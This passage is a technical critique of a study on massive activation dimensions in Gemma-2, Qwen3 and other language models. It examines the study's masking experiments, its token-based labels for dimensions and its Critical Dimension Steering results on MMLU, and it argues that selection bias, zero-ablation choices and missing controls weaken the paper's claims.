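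Each subject has 50 questions, so one question is worth 2 points. Picking the worst of 2,304 results on so short a test exaggerates the worst result, because some dimensions will look harmful by chance. But chance can't explain a loss of 51 points, and the main finding that a few dimensions matter far more than the rest still holds.

It is less clear what the model loses. Its average score of 21.97% across 57 subjects is slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. If the model had lost only its knowledge of biology, it would still do well in history. Roh and colleagues chose the most damaging dimension separately for each subject, so it could differ between subjects, but a loss this large still looks like a general breakdown in the model's ability to answer the questions.

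### The rule for choosing dimensions

Masking every dimension in turn takes thousands of test runs, so Roh and colleagues looked for a shortcut. Their score for dimension j is

s(j) = (1/L) Σ_l (1/N) Σ_n | (1/T) Σ_t h(l,t,j,n) |,

where h(l,t,j,n) is the activation at layer l, for token t of question n. To compute it for one subject:

1. For each question and each layer, average the dimension's value over all T tokens.
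2. Take the absolute value of that average.
3. Average the results over the N questions in the identification half.
4. Average over the L layers.

The 100 highest-scoring dimensions become the subject's domain-critical dimensions. The calculation uses neither the answers to the questions nor texts from other subjects.

To validate the rule, Roh and colleagues checked how many of the most damaging dimensions it catches. On average, the hundred candidates included 94.91% of the five most damaging dimensions in a subject, 89.39% of the top ten and 78.88% of the top twenty. A random hundred out of 2,304 would catch about 4%, so size is a good guide to which dimensions hurt the model when zeroed.

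The converse doesn't hold, since most of the hundred dimensions do little harm. The table compares the average loss, in percentage points, when dimensions are ranked by damage and when they are ranked by the score s(j).

| Model and ranking | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 5 | Rank 10 | Rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it, by damage | 14.56 | 9.72 | 5.82 | 4.14 | 2.28 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it, by score | 11.40 | 5.23 | 3.37 | 3.37 | 0.60 |
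| Qwen3-8B, by damage | 51.33 | 34.63 | 9.86 | 4.32 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, by score | 37.55 | 49.91 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 0.73 |

In Qwen3-8B, removing a large dimension does serious harm mostly when it is one of the two largest. Removing the fifth largest lowers the score by only 0.18 points, well under one question per subject. Removing the fifth most damaging dimension still lowers it by 9.86 points, so some dimensions that matter are elsewhere in the size ranking. But if "critical" means that the model performs clearly worse without the dimension, only a handful of the hundred dimensions in either model are critical.

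We should also expect high recall if large dimensions have no special content. Zeroing a value of 115 is a far bigger edit than zeroing a value of 1, and it also rescales the other dimensions through RMSNorm. These two effects alone would make zeroing larger dimensions more damaging.

### What the score rewards

The score depends heavily on the first token, the beginning-of-text marker. On a biology question that Roh and colleagues print in full, dimension 535 of Gemma-2-2b-it averages 932.1 over layers on the marker. Its highest value on any other token is 15.2. In a question of 100 tokens, the marker alone adds 9.3 to the average in step 1. The hundredth-ranked dimension for high-school biology scores 1.88, so dimension 535 could be zero on every other token and still make the list, unless the questions ran to about 500 tokens.

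The value of 932.1 doesn't depend on whether the question is about biology. The marker comes first, so its activations are the same whatever follows, and the value is 932.1 in both biology questions and both mathematics questions that Roh and colleagues show. Leaving the marker out of step 1 would remove this problem, but some dimensions would still be large without it. Dimension 334, which ranks first, has values between 115 and 150 on many later tokens.

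Step 4 introduces another bias because it averages raw values over layers, and activations are usually larger in some layers than in others. Suppose a typical activation is 1 in an early layer and 50 in a late one. Dimension P has values of 20 and 50 in those layers, which average 35, and dimension Q has values of 1 and 75, which average 38. Q ranks higher, even though it is only 1.5 times the typical size in the late layer and P is 20 times the typical size in the early one. Dividing each value by the typical size in its layer before averaging gives 10.5 for P and 1.25 for Q. These averages are closer to what the blocks receive, since RMSNorm rescales the vector before each block.

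The score also doesn't isolate the dimensions specific to a subject. Roh and colleagues list ten dimensions each for high-school biology and high-school mathematics, and eight appear on both lists. Both lists begin with 334, 1393, 1645 and 1068, in that order. Only 2106 and 682 are unique to the biology list, and only 987 and 1046 to the mathematics list. Subtracting each dimension's average score across all subjects would be a simple way to rank subject-specific dimensions higher.

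### Is the damage specific to a subject?

Roh and colleagues did test for specificity by masking a dimension from each subject's own list, then one of equal rank from another random subject's list. The losses in Gemma-2-2b-it, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Rank | From the subject's own list | From another subject's list |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.23 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 3.37 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 3.37 | 1.75 |
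| 15 | 1.16 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 0.21 |

Deleting a subject's own dimensions did more harm than deleting another subject's at every rank tested. This is the paper's best evidence that deletion removes something related to the subject, since a pure breakdown of the model wouldn't obviously produce this result. The evidence is weakened because the comparison starts at rank 3, leaving out the most damaging dimensions, which are also the ones that subjects are most likely to share. Even that starting point is uncertain, because the figure of 5.23 appears as rank 2 in one of the paper's tables and as rank 3 in another. Swapping dimensions between biology and mathematics can have no effect at rank 3, because both lists have dimension 1645 there.

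The larger problem is that dimensions of equal rank can differ in size. The biology list contains dimensions that are large on biology questions, so a dimension at the same rank on the law list will usually be smaller on those questions. Zeroing the law dimension is then a smaller edit and should do less harm, whatever either dimension represents. A fair control would zero a dimension of the same size on the same questions.

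### The missing average

Roh and colleagues set dimensions to zero in all their masking results, and they report no experiment that used a dimension's average instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which also relied on zeros for its main experiments, explains that zero is an arbitrary value and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. Besides the average, it lists alternatives such as the value the same component has on a different input, or the constant that degrades the model least.

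For ordinary dimensions, it may not matter much whether activations are replaced with zeros or with an average value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tried both on units (single activations inside a model) that respond to grammar, and compared the damage. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.988 or above, because average activations were close to zero and the two edits were nearly the same. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma, and only 0.541 for GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. The two methods should disagree most for large dimensions, since zero is far from normal for a dimension that averages 115.

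Owen and colleagues came closest to supplying the missing control. In Gemma-2-2B, they found that setting massive activations to zero did serious harm, but setting them to their averages did none. These activations presumably include the one in dimension 334 on the first token. Masking a dimension at every token also deletes its first-token value, so some of the damage that Roh and colleagues measured probably comes from the loss of a constant. How much is unknown, because Owen and colleagues overwrote single activations at one layer, whereas Roh and colleagues zeroed the whole dimension. Freezing dimension 334 on the first token still lets it rise on a later word like "biology", and any information about the subject would have to be in those later values.

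*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) used a design closer to the one required. It held three massive dimensions of Llama-3-8B fixed at every point between blocks, either at zero or at the dimension's median for that layer, and compared them with three random dimensions. But it studied attention sinks, so it measured attention patterns and prediction error, not exam performance. A single median for all tokens would also be the wrong constant here, because the median is an ordinary value and using it everywhere removes the first token's spike almost as thoroughly as zero does.

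Testing the Yonsei interpretation would take little compute. We would leave the first token unchanged and, on all later tokens, set one dimension to its average over texts from every subject. If biology scores fell and history scores didn't, the model would need the dimension's variation for biology. If no scores fell, the model had been relying on a constant value in that dimension. Until someone runs this test, the masking results show that Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen3-8B need certain dimensions, but not that those dimensions hold knowledge of a subject.

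### Massive values in queries and keys

The strongest recent claim that large values carry information concerns queries and keys, the two vectors that an attention head multiplies to score a pair of tokens. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that these vectors have massive values too, concentrated in similar positions across heads. They called a position massive if its size over the whole text was more than five times the average for that head. These positions are inside the heads and are not dimensions of the residual stream.

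Researchers overwrote the massive values while the model read a prompt, but not while it wrote its answer. Accuracy fell sharply on tasks that depend on information in the prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 81.3% to 15.1% on school mathematics problems, and the model went from always repeating a passkey hidden in filler text to almost never doing so. Accuracy fell less on questions about stored facts, from 99.7% to 76.4% for cities and from 92.5% to 82.0% for celebrities. Overwriting the smallest values instead made little difference to any task.

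This uneven pattern is more informative than a single large drop, because a model that had simply broken down should fail at everything. Jin and colleagues also tested models on prompts with false claims, where relying on the prompt leads to wrong answers. They told models that geographical knowledge had changed and New York was now in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. Unedited Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered about half of these questions correctly. With their massive values overwritten, they did clearly better than chance, apparently because they ignored the false claim and relied on what they had learned in training. It is far from certain that large values in the residual stream work in a similar way, but if they do, deleting them would hurt a model's ability to understand the question more than its knowledge of the subject.

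Some of the collapse may still be a general failure. Gemma-2-9B scored 1.8% at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, where guessing would score 50%, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers. Jin and colleagues also compared replacement values. On the mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B fell from 76.9% to 4.0% with an average, 1.6% with zero and 2.7% with the minimum. They took this as a sign that the method of disruption doesn't matter. But they averaged over the whole query tensor (all positions, heads and tokens), not over the massive position alone. That average is far below a massive value, so all three replacements delete whatever constant was there, and none of them separates the constant from its variation.

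## What large dimensions respond to in text

Deleting a dimension can show that a model needs it, but to find out what it represents, we have to look at how its value changes from word to word. Roh and colleagues did this for Gemma-2-2b-it and concluded that individual large dimensions detect recognisable things, such as biology terms or numbers. Some of their labels for these dimensions fit the token lists in the paper's appendix well, but others fit only one kind of text or are based on tokens where the dimension is close to zero.

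### Finding and classifying the tokens

For each token t and dimension j, Roh and colleagues averaged the activation over all L layers:

a(t,j) = (1/L) Σ_l h(l,t,j).

For single exam questions, they listed the ten tokens with the highest a(t,j). For a whole subject, they took the 100 tokens with the highest values, leaving out special tokens such as the beginning-of-text marker. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to sort these tokens into classes, including subject terms, numbers, variables, punctuation and common words.

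| Dimension | Top 100 tokens, biology questions | Top 100 tokens, mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| 334 | 84% biology terms | 53% mathematics terms, 43% general words |
| 2106 | 73% biology terms, 19% general words | 54% general words |
| 1046 | 44% general words | 34% numbers, 19% variables |

Roh and colleagues describe dimension 334 as a marker of the topic, 2106 as a detector of biology vocabulary, and 1046 as a detector of quantities and symbols. Based on the lists for single questions, they also describe dimension 1068 as responding to function words such as "the" and "to".

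Similar dimensions also appear in larger models. In Gemma-2-9b-it, 64% of the top tokens for dimension 3033 on biology questions were biology terms, and 73% of the top tokens for dimension 2685 on mathematics questions were numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, dimension 4055 is the fifth largest for both subjects and peaks on words like "biology" and "mathematics", much as dimension 334 does in the small Gemma model.

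The sorting probably inflates the shares of subject terms. GPT-4o-mini received a list of tokens without the sentences they came from, and it was instructed to prefer the subject's own classes whenever a token was relevant to the subject. That instruction makes sense for fragments such as "kary" from "eukaryotic", but it may also cause ordinary words like "energy" or "solid" to be counted as biology terms.

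### Checking the labels on single questions

For each of ten dimensions, the appendix lists the ten highest tokens on each of two biology and two mathematics questions. The pattern is clearest for dimension 1068, whose forty tokens are all function words, including "the", "of", "are" and "must". It is the fourth-largest dimension in both subjects, so one of the easiest "domain-critical" dimensions to interpret is unrelated to either domain.

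Dimension 2106 also does well. Its highest tokens include "ATP", "respiration" and "phosphorylation" on a question about cellular respiration, and "fatty", "glycerol" and "acid" on one about lipids. Most of these words would be just as common in a chemistry textbook, so the dimension may respond to chemical substances rather than to biology. Chemistry questions could settle this, but Roh and colleagues report chemistry results for only two dimensions, neither of which is 2106.

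The label "topic words" fits dimension 334 better than the claim that it classifies the domain. Its value is 147.3 on "biology" and 146.6 on "mathematics", which is too close to distinguish the two subjects. It also seems to stay active throughout the text. Its average size on biology questions is 115, partly because of huge values on the marker and on the first word, "The". Without those two tokens, the average in a 150-token question would still be about 100, provided the dimension keeps the same sign in every layer. The value on "biology" would then be only about one and a half times that of a typical token. On the lipids question, "the" (120.8) and a question mark (116.0) are both among the top ten tokens.

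Another problem is that every question begins with the same sentence, which names the subject ("... about high school biology"). Tokens can't attend to later ones, so in every mathematics question, "mathematics" in that sentence has the value 146.6 and "school" has 131.3. Roh and colleagues don't state whether their 100 tokens are distinct words or occurrences, but they mention that "chemistry" appears most often among the highest values on chemistry questions, which suggests occurrences. If so, fifty mathematics questions would supply fifty copies of each word. Those two words alone could nearly produce the reported split of 53% mathematics terms and 43% general words, assuming that the analysis left out "The". This is only a guess, but removing the opening sentence would be an easy way to test it.

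### Dimensions with mostly negative values

Roh and colleagues rank dimensions by absolute size but rank tokens by signed value. When a dimension's values are mostly negative, its highest-ranked tokens are the ones where its value is closest to zero.

Dimension 1393, the second largest in both subjects, is the clearest case of a dimension whose list of highest tokens shows where it is weakest. On the respiration question, its ten highest tokens, apart from the beginning-of-text marker, have values from −11.3 to −30.4. The averages that Roh and colleagues give for the top five dimensions imply that its average size on biology questions is at least 30. Its most extreme values are at the negative end, which the appendix doesn't print.

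The same problem affects dimension 1046, which Roh and colleagues say focuses on numbers. They cite a question about the area of a triangle, where the dimension's highest value is 0.4, on the token "2", followed by values such as −1.8 on "4" and −2.1 on "1". But 1046 is the eighth-largest dimension for mathematics, so its value on most tokens is probably well below zero, and it would be nearly inactive on digits.

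The dimension could still carry information about numbers. One that sits at −15 and rises to 0 on digits separates them from other tokens just as well as one that sits at 0 and rises to 15. But we should read the other experiments differently, because setting the first kind of dimension to zero would give every token the value that digits normally have, rather than delete a signal for numbers.

A list of the lowest tokens might have been most useful for dimension 682, which is on the biology list but not the mathematics list. Roh and colleagues counted how often each dimension was more than three standard deviations from the mean. The share of questions on which 682 passed this threshold was at least 30 percentage points higher for biology than for mathematics. Its average size on biology questions is about 11, but only its highest tokens after the marker are listed, and these are words like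 "with", "a" and "the", with values between 5.2 and −3.8. The large values must therefore be mostly negative, and they may well fall on biology terms. Listing the lowest tokens too would show whether they do.

Averaging over layers can also hide large activations. If a dimension is +20 on some token in half the layers and −20 in the other half, its a(t,j) is 0, although the rule that selects dimensions takes absolute values within each layer and could score it at 20. A value near zero may therefore mean that the dimension's activations are small or that large ones have cancelled out.

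The average also mixes early layers with late ones. A dimension could be high on "cell" because that word's starting vector is high in that dimension, in which case it would respond the same way to a prison cell. Dimension 2106 has values of 43.1, 42.1 and 41.1 on three occurrences of "ATP" in the respiration question. We would expect such close values if the dimension responded to the word itself, but the three contexts are also similar. Separate results for each layer would be more useful, especially for steering at a particular layer.

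### One dimension, several labels

The lists of large dimensions for different subjects overlap heavily, but a label based on one subject often doesn't fit another. Roh and colleagues present dimension 1807 as specific to computer science. On computer science questions, 27% of its top tokens are terms from the subject, such as "newList", and 33% are punctuation. But 1807 is also on the lists for biology and mathematics, where it peaks on "Answer", "answers", "questions" and line breaks. "Text structure" is a simpler label that covers all three subjects, because computer code also has a lot of visible structure.

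Roh and colleagues report, as further evidence of specialisation, that each subject's dimension varies most on its own subject. The variance of dimension 1807 is 105.1 on computer science, 57.1 on biology and 56.7 on mathematics, which fits the structural label as well as it fits the computer science label. The variance of dimension 2106 is 80.5 on biology and 33.5 on mathematics, or standard deviations of 9.0 and 5.8, so it still varies considerably on texts with few biology terms.

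Dimension 987 has an even less stable label: we would call it a mathematics dimension or a chemistry dimension depending on which questions we used. On mathematics questions, its highest token after the marker is "mathematics", but on chemistry questions, 41% of its top tokens are chemistry terms such as "sulfuric", "iodine" and "calcium".

Researchers ran into this problem with older models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons that seem to encode a single, simple concept but in fact encode something far more complex. As *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) summarises the result, a neuron seemed to encode entirely unrelated concepts in different datasets. The obvious precaution is to search for top tokens in a broad mixture of text, but the Yonsei analysis used exam questions in a single format, one subject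 at a time.

The analysis also lacked a control, because Roh and colleagues inspected the tokens of large dimensions only, never those of small or randomly chosen ones. Biology questions are full of biology terms, so many dimensions with no special connection to biology might have a high share of them among their top 100 tokens. For example, dimension 334 has a higher share of biology terms (84%) than dimension 2106 (73%), even though it responds just as strongly to the word "mathematics". In Llama-3.1-8B, the proposed biology dimension, 3516, has a share of only 33%, which could be below the average for that text.

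Inspecting a hundred random dimensions in the same way would provide the missing baseline. It would also test whether large dimensions are easier to interpret than small ones, which matters more to the proposal.

### Reading a dimension from its effect on predictions

Outlier dimensions in the last layer are large on most inputs, so listing their top tokens wouldn't reveal much. Macocco and colleagues instead compared the words a model predicts with and without these dimensions.

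With all 5,120 last-layer dimensions zeroed except the 36 outliers, Pythia-12B predicted only 195 distinct tokens over 50,000 Wikipedia fragments, compared with 7,504 for the full model. It predicted "the" 15,272 times. Its accuracy was still 4.7%, compared with less than 0.1% when 36 random dimensions were kept instead. Zeroing only the outliers raised the number of distinct tokens to 11,116, and lowered the correlation between how common a token is in general and how often the model predicts it from 0.70 to 0.53.

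The explanation that outliers boost common words holds for five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outliers' contributions to a word's score roughly cancel out. The third exception, Stable LM 2 12B, predicted fewer distinct tokens without its outliers (1,821, down from 8,029). Since one of the exceptions is a Gemma 2 model, we can't assume that the large dimensions of Gemma-2-2b-it boost frequent words. Dimension 1068 peaks when the model is reading words like "the", but this doesn't show that it boosts them as predictions, since the next word after "the" is rarely another "the".

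*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) tested whether a single outlier dimension could perform a task as well as the whole model. It counted a dimension as an outlier if its variance was at least five times the average. The researchers fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. For each model and task, they took the dimension with the highest variance in the last layer, chose a cutoff using training examples, and predicted one answer above the cutoff and the other below it. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five tasks.

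| Model | Full model | One outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

In GPT-2, using the value of one dimension was almost as accurate as using the whole vector, but in BERT and RoBERTa it was much less accurate. Rudman and colleagues then tested each dimension separately. On most tasks, dimensions with higher variance gave better accuracy. BERT's best dimension for each task averaged 82.2%, close to the full model, though picking the best of 768 results inflates this figure somewhat.

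This supports the idea that dimensions with high variance can carry usable information. It is weaker evidence that they have fixed meanings, because fine-tuning trained each model to make the distinction that the experiment then measured. The three largest outlier dimensions in GPT-2 were the same across tasks, so one dimension may separate good reviews from bad ones in one fine-tuned copy and paraphrases from non-paraphrases in another. Rudman and colleagues also selected dimensions by variance, not by average size.

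### What would show that a dimension has a meaning

To support the claim that dimension 2106 represents biology, we would want evidence that the dimension responds to biology terms in new texts, that it stays near its usual value on other texts, and that changing it has the effect we would predict.

We learn little from a list of top tokens about what share of a category a dimension catches, or what share of its high values fall in that category. Suppose we run a model on 10,000 tokens of mixed text, of which 500 are biology terms. One dimension exceeds a chosen cutoff on 2,000 tokens, including 450 of the biology terms. It catches 90% of the biology terms, but only 22.5% of its high values fall on them. Its top 100 tokens could still all be biology terms, in which case the list would include none of the 1,550 other tokens that exceed the cutoff.

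Features from sparse autoencoders can have the same weakness. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a "code error" feature that also fires on many things that aren't code errors. Shutting down a system whenever the feature was active would cause too many false alarms, while a higher cutoff would miss some real errors. According to the post, Anthropic measures specificity as the probability that a feature is relevant given that it is active. Someone could compute the same probability for dimension 2106 on ordinary web text. It would also help to include words with two senses, such as "cell" in a biology text and in a prison story.

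The third kind of evidence requires changing dimension 2106 on its own. Raising it while the model reads a neutral prompt should make biology terms more probable as next words, and lowering it on a biology text should make them less probable. Both effects should be larger than those of an equal change to another dimension of similar size. Macocco and colleagues came close to this standard for frequent words. Removing the outliers and isolating them had opposite effects, as their explanation predicts. Roh and colleagues report no such test of a single dimension. Their steering experiments edit at least a hundred dimensions at a time, so a higher biology score wouldn't confirm any one dimension's label.

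## Steering only the largest dimensions

A set of dimensions could be useful for steering even if nobody knew what each one represented. To test this, Roh and colleagues edited only the domain-critical dimensions of Gemma-2-2b-it and measured how many more exam questions it answered correctly. On average, this method, Critical Dimension Steering (CDS), beat whole-dimension steering. However, CDS offered five times as many settings to choose from, and most of its advantage disappears when both methods have the same number.

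### The exam experiment

The experiment covered all 57 MMLU subjects, with 50 identification questions and 50 evaluation questions in each, as in the masking tests. For each subject, the procedure was:

1. Run the unedited model on the identification questions, and separate the ones it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.
2. Average the activations over each question's tokens, then over the questions in each group. The steering vector v is the average for right answers minus the average for wrong answers.
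3. Rank the dimensions by their average size on the same 50 questions, and make a mask m that keeps the k largest.
4. Add α·(m ⊙ v) to the activations while the model answers the evaluation questions, and count the correct answers.

Activation size therefore determines only which dimensions the edit changes. The size and direction of each change depend on v, and computing v requires knowing the right answers.

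Whole-dimension steering used the same v without a mask. Roh and colleagues tried ten strengths for both methods, from 0.1 to 1.0. At a strength of 1.0, the edit is the full difference between the two averages. For CDS, they also tried five mask sizes, from 100 to 500 dimensions. They don't say which layer or layers they edited.

For each subject, they reported the best accuracy that each method reached. The table gives the change from the unedited model, in percentage points.

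| | Whole-dimension steering | CDS |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 57 subjects | +1.51 | +3.09 |
| High-school biology | 0 | +6 |
| Clinical knowledge | +6 | +12 |
| High-school mathematics | −2 | +2 |
| Formal logic | −8 | 0 |

CDS did better in 34 subjects, did worse in 5, and tied in the other 18. Roh and colleagues report larger gains in science and technology subjects, a group to which they added six medical subjects. They link these larger gains to the dimensions that seemed to respond to biology terms.

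### How much 50 questions can show

With 50 questions per subject, the gain of 6 points in biology is only three questions. If a model's true accuracy is 56.5%, its score on 50 randomly chosen questions has a standard error of

√(0.565 × 0.435 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 points. This overstates the uncertainty in comparing two methods, because both answered the same questions and neither could get an easier set. What matters is how many answers changed, which Roh and colleagues don't report. Suppose CDS changed seven answers in biology, five of them from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen 45% of the time.

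The results for single subjects, even the most striking ones, are therefore weak evidence. The average is more reliable because it covers 2,850 questions. The 1.58-point difference between the methods amounts to about 45 of them. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would rarely make one win 34 subjects and lose only 5, but the way Roh and colleagues chose the settings could produce that result.

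### The best of many settings

Roh and colleagues describe no third set of questions for choosing the strength and the mask size. They tuned both separately for each subject and reported the best accuracy over all combinations, so they used the same 50 questions to choose a setting and to measure how well it worked.

We can see the effect with a steering method that does nothing useful. Suppose every setting changes four of the 50 answers, and each change is equally likely to help or to hurt. A single setting then gains 8 points with probability 1/16 and 4 points with probability 4/16. It breaks even with probability 6/16 and otherwise loses, so the average gain is zero. If we try 20 such settings, the probability that at least one of them gains the full 8 points is

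1 − (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 72%.

If we report only the best of the 20, we should expect a gain of 6.9 points from a method that doesn't work.

| Settings tried | Expected gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.8 points |
| 20 | 6.9 points |
| 50 | 7.8 points |

Whole-dimension steering had 10 settings per subject and CDS had 50. In this example, that difference alone gives CDS a 2.0-point advantage, more than the 1.58 points that Roh and colleagues found. But the example exaggerates the bias because it treats the settings as independent. Strengths of 0.3 and 0.4 would change mostly the same answers, so 50 real settings offer far fewer than 50 separate chances. The bias favours CDS, but we can't calculate its size from the published results.

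Roh and colleagues partly addressed this in an appendix by fixing the mask size for all subjects, so each method had ten settings per subject.

| Dimensions edited | Average gain of CDS | Subjects where CDS was better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.47 | 20 / 16 / 21 |
| 200 | 1.61 | 23 / 17 / 17 |
| 300 | 1.86 | 19 / 12 / 26 |
| 400 | 1.86 | 18 / 14 / 25 |
| 500 | 2.07 | 21 / 11 / 25 |

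Whole-dimension steering gained 1.51 points, slightly more than CDS with 100 dimensions and 0.56 points less than CDS with 500. The 0.56-point lead is about 16 questions out of 2,850. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 about 11% of the time. The 500-dimension mask was also the best of the five sizes.

So about two-thirds of the original advantage came from choosing a different mask size for each subject. Roh and colleagues take this as evidence that subjects differ in how many dimensions they need. They may be right, but choosing the best of five sizes on the evaluation questions would raise the score even if every subject needed the same number. Choosing the size on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another would separate the two explanations.

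Other researchers routinely tune on one set of questions and test on another. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward five behaviours. They built each vector from 300 examples, compared layers and strengths on 50 questions, and reported accuracy on another 50. In one case, they picked the layer by how well it separated the training examples and tuned the strength on the first 50 questions. On the other 50, this setting lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 86% to 82%. The loss would not have appeared if they had reported the best result on the test questions. They also show that 50 questions can be enough when effects are large. On one behaviour, steering raised Gemma-2-9b-it's score from 24% to 98%, a gain too large to plausibly be due to chance.

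Changes of one or two points are much harder to confirm. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used MMLU to look for damage from steering toward seven behaviours. Raj chose the steering strength on 1,500 questions and checked it on 1,500 others. A setting passed if it still shifted the behaviour and Raj could be confident that accuracy on MMLU and two other tests had dropped by no more than a fixed limit. On new questions, 72.7% of settings passed with a limit of 3 points, but only 37.5% passed with a limit of 1 point. CDS's lead of 0.56 points is smaller than either limit and was measured on about twice as many questions as Raj used for MMLU alone.

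### Results on other models

Roh and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more models.

| Model | Whole-dimension steering | CDS | Unedited accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it | −0.14 | +1.40 | 70.56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.56 | +3.48 | 64.60% |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.47 | +2.42 | 73.30% |
| OLMo-2-1B-Instruct | +2.70 | +4.63 | 38.77% |

(The results for individual subjects don't quite match these averages for OLMo and Llama. For Llama, they average +1.37 and +3.05.)

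CDS performed best in every model, which Roh and colleagues see as a sign that the method is robust. This consistency makes it less likely that the result in Gemma-2-2b-it was a fluke. But it isn't evidence against a bias in the procedure, because choosing the best of more settings would favour CDS in any model.

The individual results that Roh and colleagues highlight vary a lot between models. Each cell below lists the number for whole-dimension steering first, then the number for CDS.

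| Subject | Gemma-2-2b-it | Gemma-2-9b-it | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 0 / +6 | +2 / +2 | +2 / +4 | +4 / +2 | +14 / +12 |
| Clinical knowledge | +6 / +12 | +2 / +2 | +12 / +14 | 0 / +2 | +10 / +14 |
| High-school mathematics | −2 / +2 | 0 / 0 | +6 / +4 | +6 / +10 | +2 / +8 |
| Formal logic | −8 / 0 | −2 / −8 | 0 / +6 | 0 / +2 | 0 / 0 |

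In biology, CDS was better in two models, worse in two and tied in one. This gives little support to the idea that CDS works especially well in biology because it edits dimensions for biology terms. In formal logic, CDS lost 8 points on the larger Gemma model and whole-dimension steering lost only 2, reversing the result from the smaller Gemma model. Results were more consistent in clinical knowledge, where CDS was ahead in four models and never behind.

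### The option of doing nothing

A method's best result can be a loss of 8 points because the lowest strength was 0.1, so neither method could leave the model unsteered. In formal logic, whole-dimension steering must have made Gemma-2-2b-it answer at least four fewer questions correctly at all ten strengths. Anyone using the method in practice would notice the loss and switch steering off, so Raj includes a strength of zero among the options.

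The lack of a zero setting hurts whole-dimension steering more than CDS. In Gemma-2-9b-it, whole-dimension steering lowered accuracy in 17 subjects, while CDS lowered it in 6. We can estimate the effect of a zero setting by counting every loss as 0. The average gains in that model then become 1.09 points for whole-dimension steering and 1.75 for CDS, and the difference between them falls from 1.54 to 0.67. The difference falls from 1.68 to 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, and only from 1.82 to 1.54 in OLMo. The remaining differences still include the benefit of having 50 settings instead of 10.

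Roh and colleagues argue that CDS causes fewer losses because masking out the less critical dimensions prevents interference with the model's reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the masked edits were shorter, since a shorter edit usually disturbs the model less. They don't report the share of v that lies in the largest dimensions, which determines how much shorter the masked edits were. If the share is small, CDS may avoid damage mainly by making a smaller edit. If it is large, the two methods make almost the same edit, and it would be surprising if the small part that CDS leaves out caused most of the harm.

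### What right minus wrong measures

The steering vector v is supposed to point from incorrect reasoning toward correct reasoning, but it is the difference between averages over two small groups of questions. At 56.5% accuracy, the model would get about 28 questions right and 22 wrong. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so their wrong-answer group is smaller. Gemma-2-9b-it gets 96% of the evaluation questions on government and politics right. If it did as well on the identification questions, the average for wrong answers would come from about two questions, and v would mostly reflect whatever was unusual about them.

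The length of the questions could also affect the vector. In dimension 535 of Gemma-2-2b-it, the beginning-of-text marker adds 932.1/80 ≈ 11.7 to the average in a question of 80 tokens, but only 932.1/120 ≈ 7.8 in a question of 120 tokens. If the model did better on shorter questions, and the two groups had these average lengths, v would have an entry of about 3.9 in dimension 535 that had nothing to do with reasoning. That is more than three times the average size of a dimension on biology questions. The mask keeps the dimensions where such accidental differences have the largest effect. Leaving the marker out of the averages would remove the problem, but Roh and colleagues don't mention doing so.

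A good control would be to randomly shuffle the "right" and "wrong" labels on the questions and build a vector in the same way. Raj did this for behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the real vectors had much larger effects than the shuffled ones. If shuffled labels raised MMLU scores as much as real ones, the gains would come from selection or from the disturbance itself.

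Steering can also change which answer letter a model prefers. If a model chooses B too rarely on a set of physics questions, any edit that makes B more likely will raise its score without making it better at physics. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested for this by asking models to classify behaviour as taboo, normal or expected, using the letters A, B and C for the three labels. They built steering vectors that favoured one label over another, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors.

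In all five reassignments, steering had a larger effect in favour of the old letter than the new one. If the vectors had captured the meaning of the labels, steering should have favoured the new letter for the wanted label. In one reassignment, the score of the old letter rose by 3.00 relative to its rival, while the score for the intended meaning fell by 0.33. The result depends on the task. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of moral judgements, meaning mattered more overall. In a similar test, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that part of the steering effect stayed with the literal answer label, which is evidence against an abstract signal for "correct answer".

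The risk may be smaller in the Yonsei experiment, because Roh and colleagues averaged activations over whole questions. Gao and colleagues built their main vectors from activations just before the answer, where a preference for a letter should be strongest. Roh and colleagues could check for such a preference by shuffling the answer options in the evaluation questions. A real improvement in knowledge should remain after shuffling.

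### Random masks and the length of the edit

In a second test, on refusals, CDS had a larger effect than whole-dimension steering while editing only 13% of the dimensions, but it reduced text quality.

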